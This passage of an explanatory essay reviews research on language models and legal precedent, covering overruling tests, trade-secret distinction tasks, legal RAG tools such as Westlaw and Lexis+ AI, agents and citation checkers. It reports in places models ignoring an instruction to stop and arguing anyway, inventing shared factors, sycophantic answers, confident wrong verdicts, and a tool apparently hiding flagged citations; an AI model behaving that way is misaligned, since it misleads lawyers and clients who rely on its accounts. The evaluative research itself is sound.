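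The models generally did worse on older decisions. GPT-5 answered correctly on 82.5% of those made since 1954, 53.9% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% of the earliest ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 74.7% to 64.7%. The earliest group has only 17 decisions, of which GPT-5 got six right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and unfamiliar citation styles. Recall from training data could also contribute, because modern writers discuss recent overrulings more often, and the test can't separate recall from reading the opinion.

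The team then made the question easier by naming both cases and asking whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always "true", but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it for only 100 of the 236 pairs and answered "unknown" for 131. It had correctly named the overruled case in 173 of the same decisions, so it could evidently often find the answer but failed to confirm it. GPT-5 was right about 178 pairs and answered "unknown" for only three, but it wrongly denied the other 55 overrulings.

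When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly answered "false" every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on shallow logic, such as comparing dates, than on legal comprehension. But a model that always answered "false" would also have got every reversed question right, and no pair in the test involved a later case that merely distinguished or limited the earlier one. The results therefore can't show how often a model would declare a sound precedent overruled, a mistake that could lead a lawyer to abandon a winning argument.

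### Which differences matter

Once a precedent has passed these checks, the lawyer has to compare it with the new case. Priya's opponents would point out that Hale gave up his keys and she did not. This distinction hurts her because it concerns control, an element of the rule. But if nobody could leave the garage unless the attendant raised a barrier, she could argue that the garage controlled her car anyway. A difference in facts is therefore only as important as the legal point it supports, and another fact may support the same point.

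In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of argument into formal rules so that a program could compute the right answers. They built on CATO, a 1990s system for teaching law students to argue from cases, and used American trade secret law, which protects confidential business information. The rules represent each case as a list of factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. For example, adopting security measures favours the plaintiff, and disclosing the information in a public forum favours the defendant. A diagram uses strong or weak links to connect factors to broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and to connect those concerns to legal issues.

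The models had to complete three tasks.

**Task 1** was to list the distinctions. A factor is a distinction if it helped the side that won the precedent and is missing from the new case, or if it helps the side that lost the precedent and appears only in the new case.

**Task 2** was to analyse a single distinction. A lawyer can emphasise the distinction if it supports a concern or issue that has no effective support in the other case. A lawyer can downplay it if a different factor in the other case effectively supports the same concern or issue. Support is effective if every link in the chain from the factor to the concern or issue is strong. A chain with a weak link is also effective, unless the opposing side has a factor with a strong chain to the same concern or issue.

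**Task 3** was to find every significant distinction, meaning every one that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

In the paper's example, the precedent is a case that a company lost because it had no security measures. The new plaintiff had none either and had also waived confidentiality, but the former employee it is suing knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge is a distinction because it favours the plaintiff and was absent from the precedent. Since nothing else in the precedent showed that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, the new plaintiff can emphasise the distinction and the former employee can't downplay it.

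Each model received 253 generated problems per task, with four factors in each case. Every model got every Task 1 problem right. The table shows accuracy on the other tasks and the average number of tokens the reasoning models used before giving right and wrong answers.

| Model | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 2 tokens, right / wrong | Task 3 tokens, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23.3% | 3,081 / 4,456 | 6,126 / 7,355 |
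| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 21.7% | 2,977 / 2,951 | 7,371 / 6,896 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 78.7% | 34.0% | 9,246 / 10,872 | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 22.5% | 1,568 / 1,865 | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 11.5% | 5,088 / 5,250 | 15,263 / 15,290 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 30.0% | 0.0% | none | none |

Accuracy falls between Tasks 2 and 3 partly because a single wrong distinction makes the whole Task 3 answer wrong. Suppose a problem contains four distinctions, as one example in the paper does, and a model judges each independently with its Task 2 accuracy. The reasoning version of Qwen3 would then get all four right 38% of the time (0.787 to the fourth power), close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would do so 72% of the time, but it scored only 23%. Accumulated errors could therefore explain most of Qwen3's failures but not GPT-5's. GPT-5 seems to have had additional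 trouble when it had to find and weigh all the distinctions at once.

On one problem, GPT-OSS-120B correctly listed the distinctions between a new case and a precedent but got the answer wrong because it missed one path through the diagram linking factors to legal issues. The two companies in the new case sold identical products, which was not true in the precedent. The model decided that this distinction was significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same legal issue. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, and the diagram links that factor to the same issue through a concern about questionable means.

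### Does thinking longer make the answer worse?

Zhang and colleagues report that models consistently used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones, but "consistently" is too strong. GPT-5 used 45% more tokens on Task 2 when it was wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens for wrong answers on both tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages for right and wrong answers on Task 3 differ by only 27 tokens.

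Demir cites this finding to support the view that more reasoning alone won't stop models from hallucinating, but it is weak evidence. Difficult problems take longer and produce more mistakes, so wrong answers would tend to be longer even if every extra token helped. Qwen3 did far better with reasoning than without it, rising from 30.0% to 78.7% on Task 2 and from zero to 34.0% on Task 3. Testing whether a model overthinks would require giving it the same problems with different limits on reasoning.

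For most of these models, a long chain of reasoning was a mild sign that the answer was wrong, though it may look thorough to a lawyer.

The formal problems also differ from legal practice. The models received lists of factors instead of opinions, and the diagram showed which facts were relevant to which legal question. Lawyers have to work that out themselves, and they often disagree. On the other hand, a model's training data may include many discussions of a real dispute, which the model can adapt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this familiarity hides the same weakness when models work on ordinary legal text, though their experiment didn't test it.

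### Arguing from cases with nothing in common

Sometimes a precedent doesn't help at all. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would stop short of making an argument in such cases. Eight models were asked to write three-step arguments in which the plaintiff compares the current case to a helpful precedent, the defendant distinguishes that precedent and cites another, and the plaintiff distinguishes the defendant's precedent. The instructions told the model to write a set phrase and stop if it found no common factors to support an analogy.

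In 30 problems, the current case shared no factors with either precedent, so the model should have stopped instead of arguing. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of them, Qwen-QwQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a DeepSeek model in seven and Llama 3 70B in one. Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o-mini argued every time.

Most of these arguments contained few invented facts. The team's accuracy score, which falls when a model assigns a case a factor it doesn't have, ranged from 84.9% to 99.2% on these problems. In one failure, GPT-4o correctly listed facts that favoured the plaintiff but offered no precedent that shared them. Someone who checked only that the cases existed and the facts were accurate would have approved the argument. The DeepSeek model made a cruder mistake. Its reasoning began by stating that it should stop if there were no common factors, but it then claimed that two of the plaintiff's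 factors also appeared in the precedent.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what the models left out when the cases did have factors in common. In the standard version of the task, GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the factors in the three cases, and GPT-4o-mini only 42%. In one argument, Llama 3 8B overlooked that a former employee had brought product development information to the defendant in both the current case and the precedent, which was one of the plaintiff's best points of comparison. A low score isn't always a fault, because advocates leave out facts that don't help them, and the non-reasoning models had at most 500 tokens for the whole argument.

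All eight models date from before the summer of 2025, and even then GPT-4o followed the instruction most of the time. Newer models may do better. But the tendency to use whatever authority is available had not disappeared in Demir's CaseHOLD test, where several of the more recent models still chose a holding for most of the questions that had no right one.

### Following precedent more strictly than judges do

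The most favourable evidence comes from experiments in which models acted as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Under a strict view of the law, only the precedent should affect the ruling.

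Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. The human judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant facts. Posner later said in a lecture, "The AI was a formalist." According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the pattern held in another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, where the human judges were inconsistent.

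Whether this makes the model better than the judges depends on what judges are supposed to do. According to a Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result could reveal either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes Posner and Saran treating judges' departures from the rules as a possible strength. GPT-4o's decisions were much like those of students who had judged the same case, so its strictness may resemble that of someone who has learned the rules but never had to live with the results of applying them.

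The war crimes experiment required much less than the tests on trade secrets. The researchers had already chosen the precedent and determined whether the lower court's decision agreed with it. GPT-4o only had to give the precedent more weight than sympathy for the defendant. It didn't have to find the case, check whether a later court had overruled it, or decide which of several distinctions mattered. A model that followed *Hale* whenever someone cited it would also be strongly influenced by precedent, but it would get Priya's case wrong.

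Expert grading also gives mixed results. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, the expert found no unsound analysis, but the prompts had supplied the arguments for each side. On the Japanese bar exam, models had to spot the issues and build the arguments themselves, and o3 earned less than a third of the marks when given only the questions. Graders who read a whole essay can reward a sensible application of the law despite a bad citation, whereas answers to Task 3 earned no credit if they missed even one distinction. The scores therefore measure different things, and the exams also differ in country, language and subject.

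Posner and Saran's method of changing one feature of a case at a time could also directly test how models apply precedent. A tester could give a model both garage cases and change only who kept Priya's keys. Her claim should become much stronger if she handed them over, but stay the same if the tester changed the colour of her ticket or replaced her car with a boat.

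## What retrieval and citation checking fix, and what they miss

The usual remedy for a model's poor memory of case law is to let it look cases up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for text related to the user's question and adds what it finds to the prompt. *Hallucination-Free* compares this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. Legal research companies have made strong claims for the method. In a February 2024 interview, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's AI tool "to nearly zero".

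### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a thief takes Priya's car from a staffed garage while she has the keys, and she asks a legal RAG tool whether the garage must pay. The tool's software has already divided every opinion and statute into short passages, because a long document is hard to compare with a one-line question. This can separate a rule from its exception. For example, section 3 of the trailer Act could end up in one passage and section 4 in the next.

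The software then searches the passages. A keyword method such as BM25 scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. An embedding method turns the question and the passages into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. Both methods will probably rank *Hale v. Dockside Garage* above *Marsh v. Quay Moorings*, although *Marsh*, the boat case, is closer to Priya's position.

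A search for similar text nearly always returns something, even when nothing in the collection answers the question. *Hallucination-Free* tested Lexis+ AI, a chatbot from the legal publisher LexisNexis, by asking for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The chatbot returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the order used the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words.

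Next, the software ranks the results and keeps the top few. If it keeps ten passages and *Marsh* ranks eleventh, the model never receives it. Developers can add filters for the court, the date and later treatment. Without them, a similar case from a neighbouring state may displace one that binds Priya's court.

The model may then receive only an excerpt of each case. If the excerpt of *Hale* leaves out the paragraph about the keys, the model is missing the fact that decided the case. Even if the model receives the right paragraph, its answer can misstate it. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a federal court described a game company's announcement that it would recognise players' intellectual property in the content they created. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognised these rights.

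Finally, the tool attaches citations. A link can lead to a real and relevant case that doesn't support the sentence. Lexis+ AI stated a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, that let police search a car for a driver's documents, and cited *People v. Lopez*. The link worked, but *Lopez* is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

Hiding doubtful citations can make errors harder to catch. The researchers noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and suppressed those that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. If so, users had no citation to check for the sentences most likely to be wrong.

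### The 2024 test of commercial tools

*Hallucination-Free* appeared in 2025, but the researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 covered simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

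People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer was accurate if it was correct and its citations supported its main points. It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or was misgrounded, which here included citing a source that did not apply. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another reviewer independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades on 85% of them.

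| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI mainly because it often gave no usable answer. About 46% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two had access to cases and statutes.

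Without search, GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to a chart in *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), from the online legal research journal LLRX. Search therefore seems to have helped, though not always by much. Westlaw's tool, which apparently ran on GPT-4, still hallucinated on a third of the questions.

The researchers compared each hallucination with the documents the tool had retrieved and looked for likely causes. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed. The columns can add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

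| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Some of the failed searches show that finding the right case can itself take legal reasoning. One question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the underlying issue was negligence. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy rule by describing a deadline in tax court.

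Westlaw's tool often found documents that seemed relevant but misread them, so better search would not have fixed most of its errors. For example, it reported that under *Robers v. United States* (2014), a lender that receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money it lost, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite.

The tools did best on questions with false premises. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user's mistake, whereas GPT-4 had accepted most false premises in the recall tests by Dahl and colleagues. The grading partly explains this result, because on these questions a refusal that noted a lack of relevant sources also counted as correct.

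The researchers chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims, so the rates do not measure how often lawyers received bad answers in everyday use. The products have also changed since the study, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading it with caution because its criticisms appear to concern older versions.

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". *Luther v. Locke* meets that standard because the link leads to a real case. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted access only after the researchers published their first results, which did not cover that tool.

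### Eight research systems in 2026

Outsiders can't change the parts of a commercial tool to see which one causes an error. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) studied systems built from interchangeable parts, pairing two search methods, BM25 and an embedding model called E5, with four language models. The systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code.

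Das and colleagues split each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
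| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

The better search method depended on the model. Replacing BM25 with E5 helped GPT-4 on both sets of questions and hurt GPT-5 on both. A developer who chose a search method by testing it with one model could therefore end up with the worse method after switching to another model.

Long answers can contain an error even when nearly every claim is right. With BM25 retrieval, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and on average 1.5% of them were hallucinated. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer would be 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or about 24%, which is close to the observed 20.1%. Half of the 30 answers with hallucinations contained only one. Answer length may also explain part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate in 2024, since its tool wrote the longest answers.

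Das and colleagues then tested six of the eight systems, leaving out Mixtral, on 142 new questions written by a legal expert. They conclude that the main patterns held. Llama remained the weakest model overall, but GPT-5 with BM25, previously the best system on the civil code, went from 8.3% to 33.8% there, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 did best, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code.

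The paper also gives a stricter rate, meant to count only claims that the evidence contradicts. Das and colleagues use it to argue that GPT-5 avoids serious errors better than GPT-4. But on the expert's GDPR questions, GPT-4 with E5 had a strict rate of 18.3% and an ordinary rate of 4.2%. A count of contradicted claims can't exceed a count that also includes unsupported ones, so the two rates must come from different comparisons, which makes the argument about GPT-5 hard to assess.

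False premises caused more trouble here than in the 2024 test. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. On 26 such questions that the expert wrote, between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers contained a hallucination, depending on the system. These questions are hard for a search engine because a law seldom lists the duties it does not impose. The model has to infer that the duty doesn't exist from retrieved text that may be about something closely related.

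None of the eight systems is a commercial product, and most of the models are old. Das and colleagues also list expert review of the hallucination labels as future work.

### Agents that reach the right answer for the wrong reason

In a basic RAG system, the software searches once and the model answers. An agent is a model that can plan its own searches, read the results and search again. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 legal agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. Fifteen paired one of five models with one of three agent designs, two general-purpose and one built for law. The other three came from a family of models trained for legal search.

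A language model read the full record of each attempt and looked for 27 kinds of error. Some were legal, such as citing a non-existent statute or omitting an exception, and others concerned the process, such as misreading a search result. The agents made at least one error in 89.0% to 98.7% of attempts.

These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had failed it on all four of their attempts, and any single error counted against an agent. The comparisons between agents are more informative. GPT-5.4 made process errors in 46% of attempts under the legal design, compared with 60% and 67% under the two general-purpose ones. Its rate of legal errors was 90% or slightly higher under all three, so organising the searches better evidently did little to improve its handling of the law.

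Zhou and colleagues also examined attempts in which the agent's final answer was correct. On average, 68% of these still contained a legal error and 37% contained a process error. In the trailer example, an agent might tell Ana that she needs no permit because a trailer has no engine. The answer is right for her five-day hire, but the same reasoning would fail for a ten-day one. The share with a legal error is probably lower for easier questions, because lucky guesses make up more of the correct answers when a question is hard enough that six models get it wrong.

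Mistakes about time limits and mistakes about how to appeal occurred in the same attempt 2.8 times as often as they would by chance, so a lawyer who finds a wrong deadline in an agent's answer has good reason to check the appeal route too.

### Checking citations after the text is written

A separate tool can also check a finished document for errors. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test for such tools, from 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The team inserted errors of the five types described earlier into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are the statements of holdings that the team had checked by hand. Of the 4,499 citations in the test, 1,107 contain an error.

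Liu and colleagues tested five models on 390 of the texts, first without search and then as agents with up to 30 steps per text. The agents could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion and search inside it. They kept a written record of which citations they had confirmed. The team also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with Claude Opus 4.8.

Three measures describe the results. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. F1 combines them:

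F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. GPT-5 with search had a recall of 84.4% but a precision of 40.8%, which gave it an F1 score of 55.0%.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 45.2% |
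| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 20.7% |

Search increased every model's recall, including a gain of 26 percentage points for GPT-5. But it lowered the F1 scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B because those models produced so many more false alarms.

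### What false alarms cost the reader

The published percentages imply that the test texts contained about 314 errors. GPT-5 found 265 of them and raised roughly 385 false alarms, about one per text. Nearly a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, a far higher share than in a careful lawyer's brief.

Suppose a brief has 100 citations and two are bad. If GPT-5 raised false alarms at the same rate per good citation as in the test, it would raise about 36 and find one or two real errors. Claude Code would raise about six false alarms and find one real error on average. Checking GPT-5's 38 alarms would still take less time than checking 100 citations, but a reader who has dismissed thirty false ones may not look carefully at the next. The main risk with Claude Code is that its short list of alarms can look reassuring, even though it missed more than a third of the errors in the test.

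Checking long briefs also takes a lot of computation. GPT-5 used 15.3 steps per text on average, or about four per citation. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations, so it would take more than 4,000 steps at that rate.

### Wrong pages and missing cases

The share of errors found depended heavily on the type.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
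|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations overstate how well these checkers would catch citations invented by a chatbot. Liu and colleagues made their fake citations with law reports that don't exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", while a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series. The scores for misrepresentation may also be too high. Of the 416 misrepresentation errors, 258 are in the 300 statements of holdings. Because 86% of those statements are wrong, a checker that flags nearly every statement does well on them.

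Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites to a lack of access. Page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, and 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

But access can't explain all the missed errors. About 25 of the 49 errors that GPT-5 missed were wrong pincites. If the copies without page numbers were spread evenly, they would account for only about 11 of those 25. Qwen3.6-27B found 51% of the wrong pincites and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 19%, although both used the same free database.

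The team's own analysis also suggests that the agent itself caused many of the misses. Of the misses analysed, 36.7% happened because GPT-5 used up its 30 steps before checking the citation. Another 30.6% came from reliability failures, such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. In 39.7% of the texts, GPT-5 looked up the same citation more than once. Missing documents may still explain some of the wasted steps, because agents often repeated a search after reaching a dead end.

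The test also contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33, and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the missing citations from other sources. In one case, *Walters v. Benedict College* (2006), it found a court filing on the web that quoted the same Westlaw number. It found no copy of the opinion but correctly did not treat the missing copy as proof that the citation was invented.

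Missing cases probably explain only a small part of the false alarms. GPT-5's 33 mistaken flags are less than a tenth of its estimated total of false alarms, though a missing opinion could also cause false alarms about its quotations and holding. Full access to Westlaw would help with pincites and obscure cases, but a checker that flags citations as readily as GPT-5 would probably still flag many good ones.

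For people without a lawyer, access is a more serious obstacle. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query, and CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers nearly all decisions since 2001, and an Ontario tribunal has said that anyone can check whether a case exists with "a simple search on CanLII".

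### Mistakes from before language models

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms pointed to real errors that lawyers had made years before ChatGPT was available. One brief cited "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*, and another gave "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659. Liu and colleagues list 17 such errors, most of them a wrong letter, number or word.

They corrected the answer key to include these errors. This was fair to GPT-5, but they had checked for errors only where GPT-5 flagged them, so the other models could not get credit for errors that GPT-5 missed. The errors also show that a wrong citation is weak evidence of AI use, since a human typist can easily turn a real citation into one that matches no case.

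### Which remedy suits which error

Suppose a chatbot drafts a memo for Priya with four faults. The first is a citation to a garage case that nobody can find. The model lacked the knowledge and made up a case, so the remedy is to search a database before writing and look up each citation afterwards. Search can help a great deal with missing knowledge, as it did with amended German statutes in Prior and colleagues' test.

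The memo also cites *Marsh* for the rule that a garage must always pay for a stolen car. *Marsh* exists, so a lookup will pass the citation, and someone has to compare the memo's sentence with the opinion. A second model can make a first comparison, but even the best model in the PARCEL test accepted some unsupported claims when given the whole decision. A checker that sees only the excerpt used to write the memo may repeat the original mistake.

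The third fault is a statement that state law requires garages to employ guards. The search returned several laws about garages but none with that rule, and the model guessed. Searching again may not help, because the search returns the closest laws it can find, even if none contains the rule. The tool must be allowed to report that it found no such rule, and its developers must not score that reply as a failure. Accepting an answer only when two models agree, as Demir tried, can catch some guesses, but it leaves more questions for a person to review.

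Finally, the memo argues that the garage controlled Priya's car because nobody could leave until an attendant raised the barrier. Every citation is real and every description of a case is accurate. But neither *Hale* nor *Marsh* involved a barrier, so no database can confirm that a barrier counts as control. A lawyer has to read both opinions, decide whether a barrier is similar enough to holding the keys, and expect the garage's lawyer to argue that it isn't.

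## Does a preference for fluency explain the errors?

People often explain wrong legal output by saying that language models put fluency before accuracy. This can mean four different things:

- training scores wording and not truth;
- models have no internal signal of what is true;
- gains in fluency cost accuracy;
- fluent prose hides errors from readers.

Each claim can be true without the others. If fluent prose hides errors, for instance, lawyers will file more bad briefs even if fluency plays no part in causing the errors. Only the claim that fluency reduces accuracy implies that good prose itself causes errors.

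### Whether training scores truth

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that models recombine strings of characters statistically, so truth is not a relevant criterion for their answers and can't easily become one. The pretraining loss has no term for truth, but truth affects it indirectly, through facts that many documents repeat. *Truthful AI* (2021) concludes that language modelling produces systems that are somewhat truthful by default but is unlikely to produce fully truthful ones.

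The indirect route fails where people often write falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on 817 questions designed to catch them repeating human misconceptions. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the problem doesn't depend on the model's age.

People penalize factual errors when they rate text, but not by much. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts, mostly by models, and another group rate the overall quality of the same texts. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and distortions of the source lowered it much less. Training on such ratings therefore penalizes a model more for refusing a reasonable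 request than for getting a fact wrong.

Developers can also reward accuracy directly. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) found that ordinary training on human feedback sometimes made a Llama model's summaries less factual, while training on automatic scores for factual consistency made them more factual. Training therefore does reward truth, but unevenly, and how much depends on what the corpus repeats and what the developers check.

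### Whether models carry a signal of truth

Researchers look for such a signal by running true and false statements through a model, recording its internal activity, and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on a new kind of statement, the activity it picks up is probably related to truth in general.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes could classify simple factual statements as true or false almost perfectly from the fourth layer, early in the model's computation. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, a probe trained on plain statements got negated ones backwards. It would classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in Spain" as false. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

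More capable models also seem to represent truth more consistently. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct carried over to negated statements on all six topics, while probes trained on Llama-2-7B carried over on none.

Other results are less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and concluded that models have different signals of truth for different tasks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on statements that were neither true nor false. Probes with only two categories often labelled them true or false with high confidence, and probes with a third category did much better. A two-category probe might make the same mistake with a statement about unsettled law.

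The signal for good grammar appears to be more uniform than the signal for truth. According to *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others too, though less accurately. This gives some support to the fluency explanation, because a model that tracks grammar more reliably than truth would tend to be more fluent than accurate. But the grammar and truth studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough.

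A model can also contain the right answer and give a wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied questions that the model answered incorrectly, although researchers could decode evidence for the correct answer from its internal activity. In such cases, the signal for the correct answer is too weak, relative to the signal for the alternative, to determine the output.

The confidence models state in legal answers is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict, the supporting statute, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 in 6.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0%, and Meta AI in 31.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and reach a definitive verdict,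 which probably encouraged overconfidence, as John and colleagues acknowledge.

Larger models, at least, have an internal signal of truth for simple facts. Whether they have one for legal propositions is an open question, because these probe results don't concern holdings or statutes. Researchers could investigate this using the altered claims in the PARCEL test. They could train a probe on claims that reverse an outcome, then see whether it also catches claims that present a dissent as the majority's view.

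### Whether better prose costs accuracy

Training for style can damage accuracy. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows how this happens and how to prevent it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable.

Yamamoto and Kawahara taught a small Llama model 8,819 facts that had changed over time, including the old and new versions and the period when each was true. The model then answered 88.5% of test questions correctly. Next, they built training pairs with a prepared correct answer marked as preferred and the model's own answer marked as rejected. In 85.2% of the pairs, the model's answer was also correct and differed only in style, such as length and wording. Standard DPO made these correct answers less probable too, and accuracy fell to 73.8%.

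Their remedy was to reverse the preference in the pairs that differed only in style. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual error, each reversed pair gets the weight

w = p/(1 − p)

Suppose 20 of 100 pairs contain a factual error and the other 80 differ only in style. Then w, the weight on each reversed pair, is 0.25. The 20 ordinary pairs push the model towards the preferred style with a total weight of 20, and the 80 reversed pairs push it away with a total weight of 80 × 0.25, which is also 20. The two effects cancel, so the model learns mainly from the factual differences. With this change, accuracy rose to 98.2%.

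The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair. The test used small models and one training run per method, and a language model graded the answers. Still, two other small models showed the same pattern. In a separate reading test, standard DPO lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 52.8% with one group of settings but made almost no difference with another. The corrected method raised accuracy to 59.2%.

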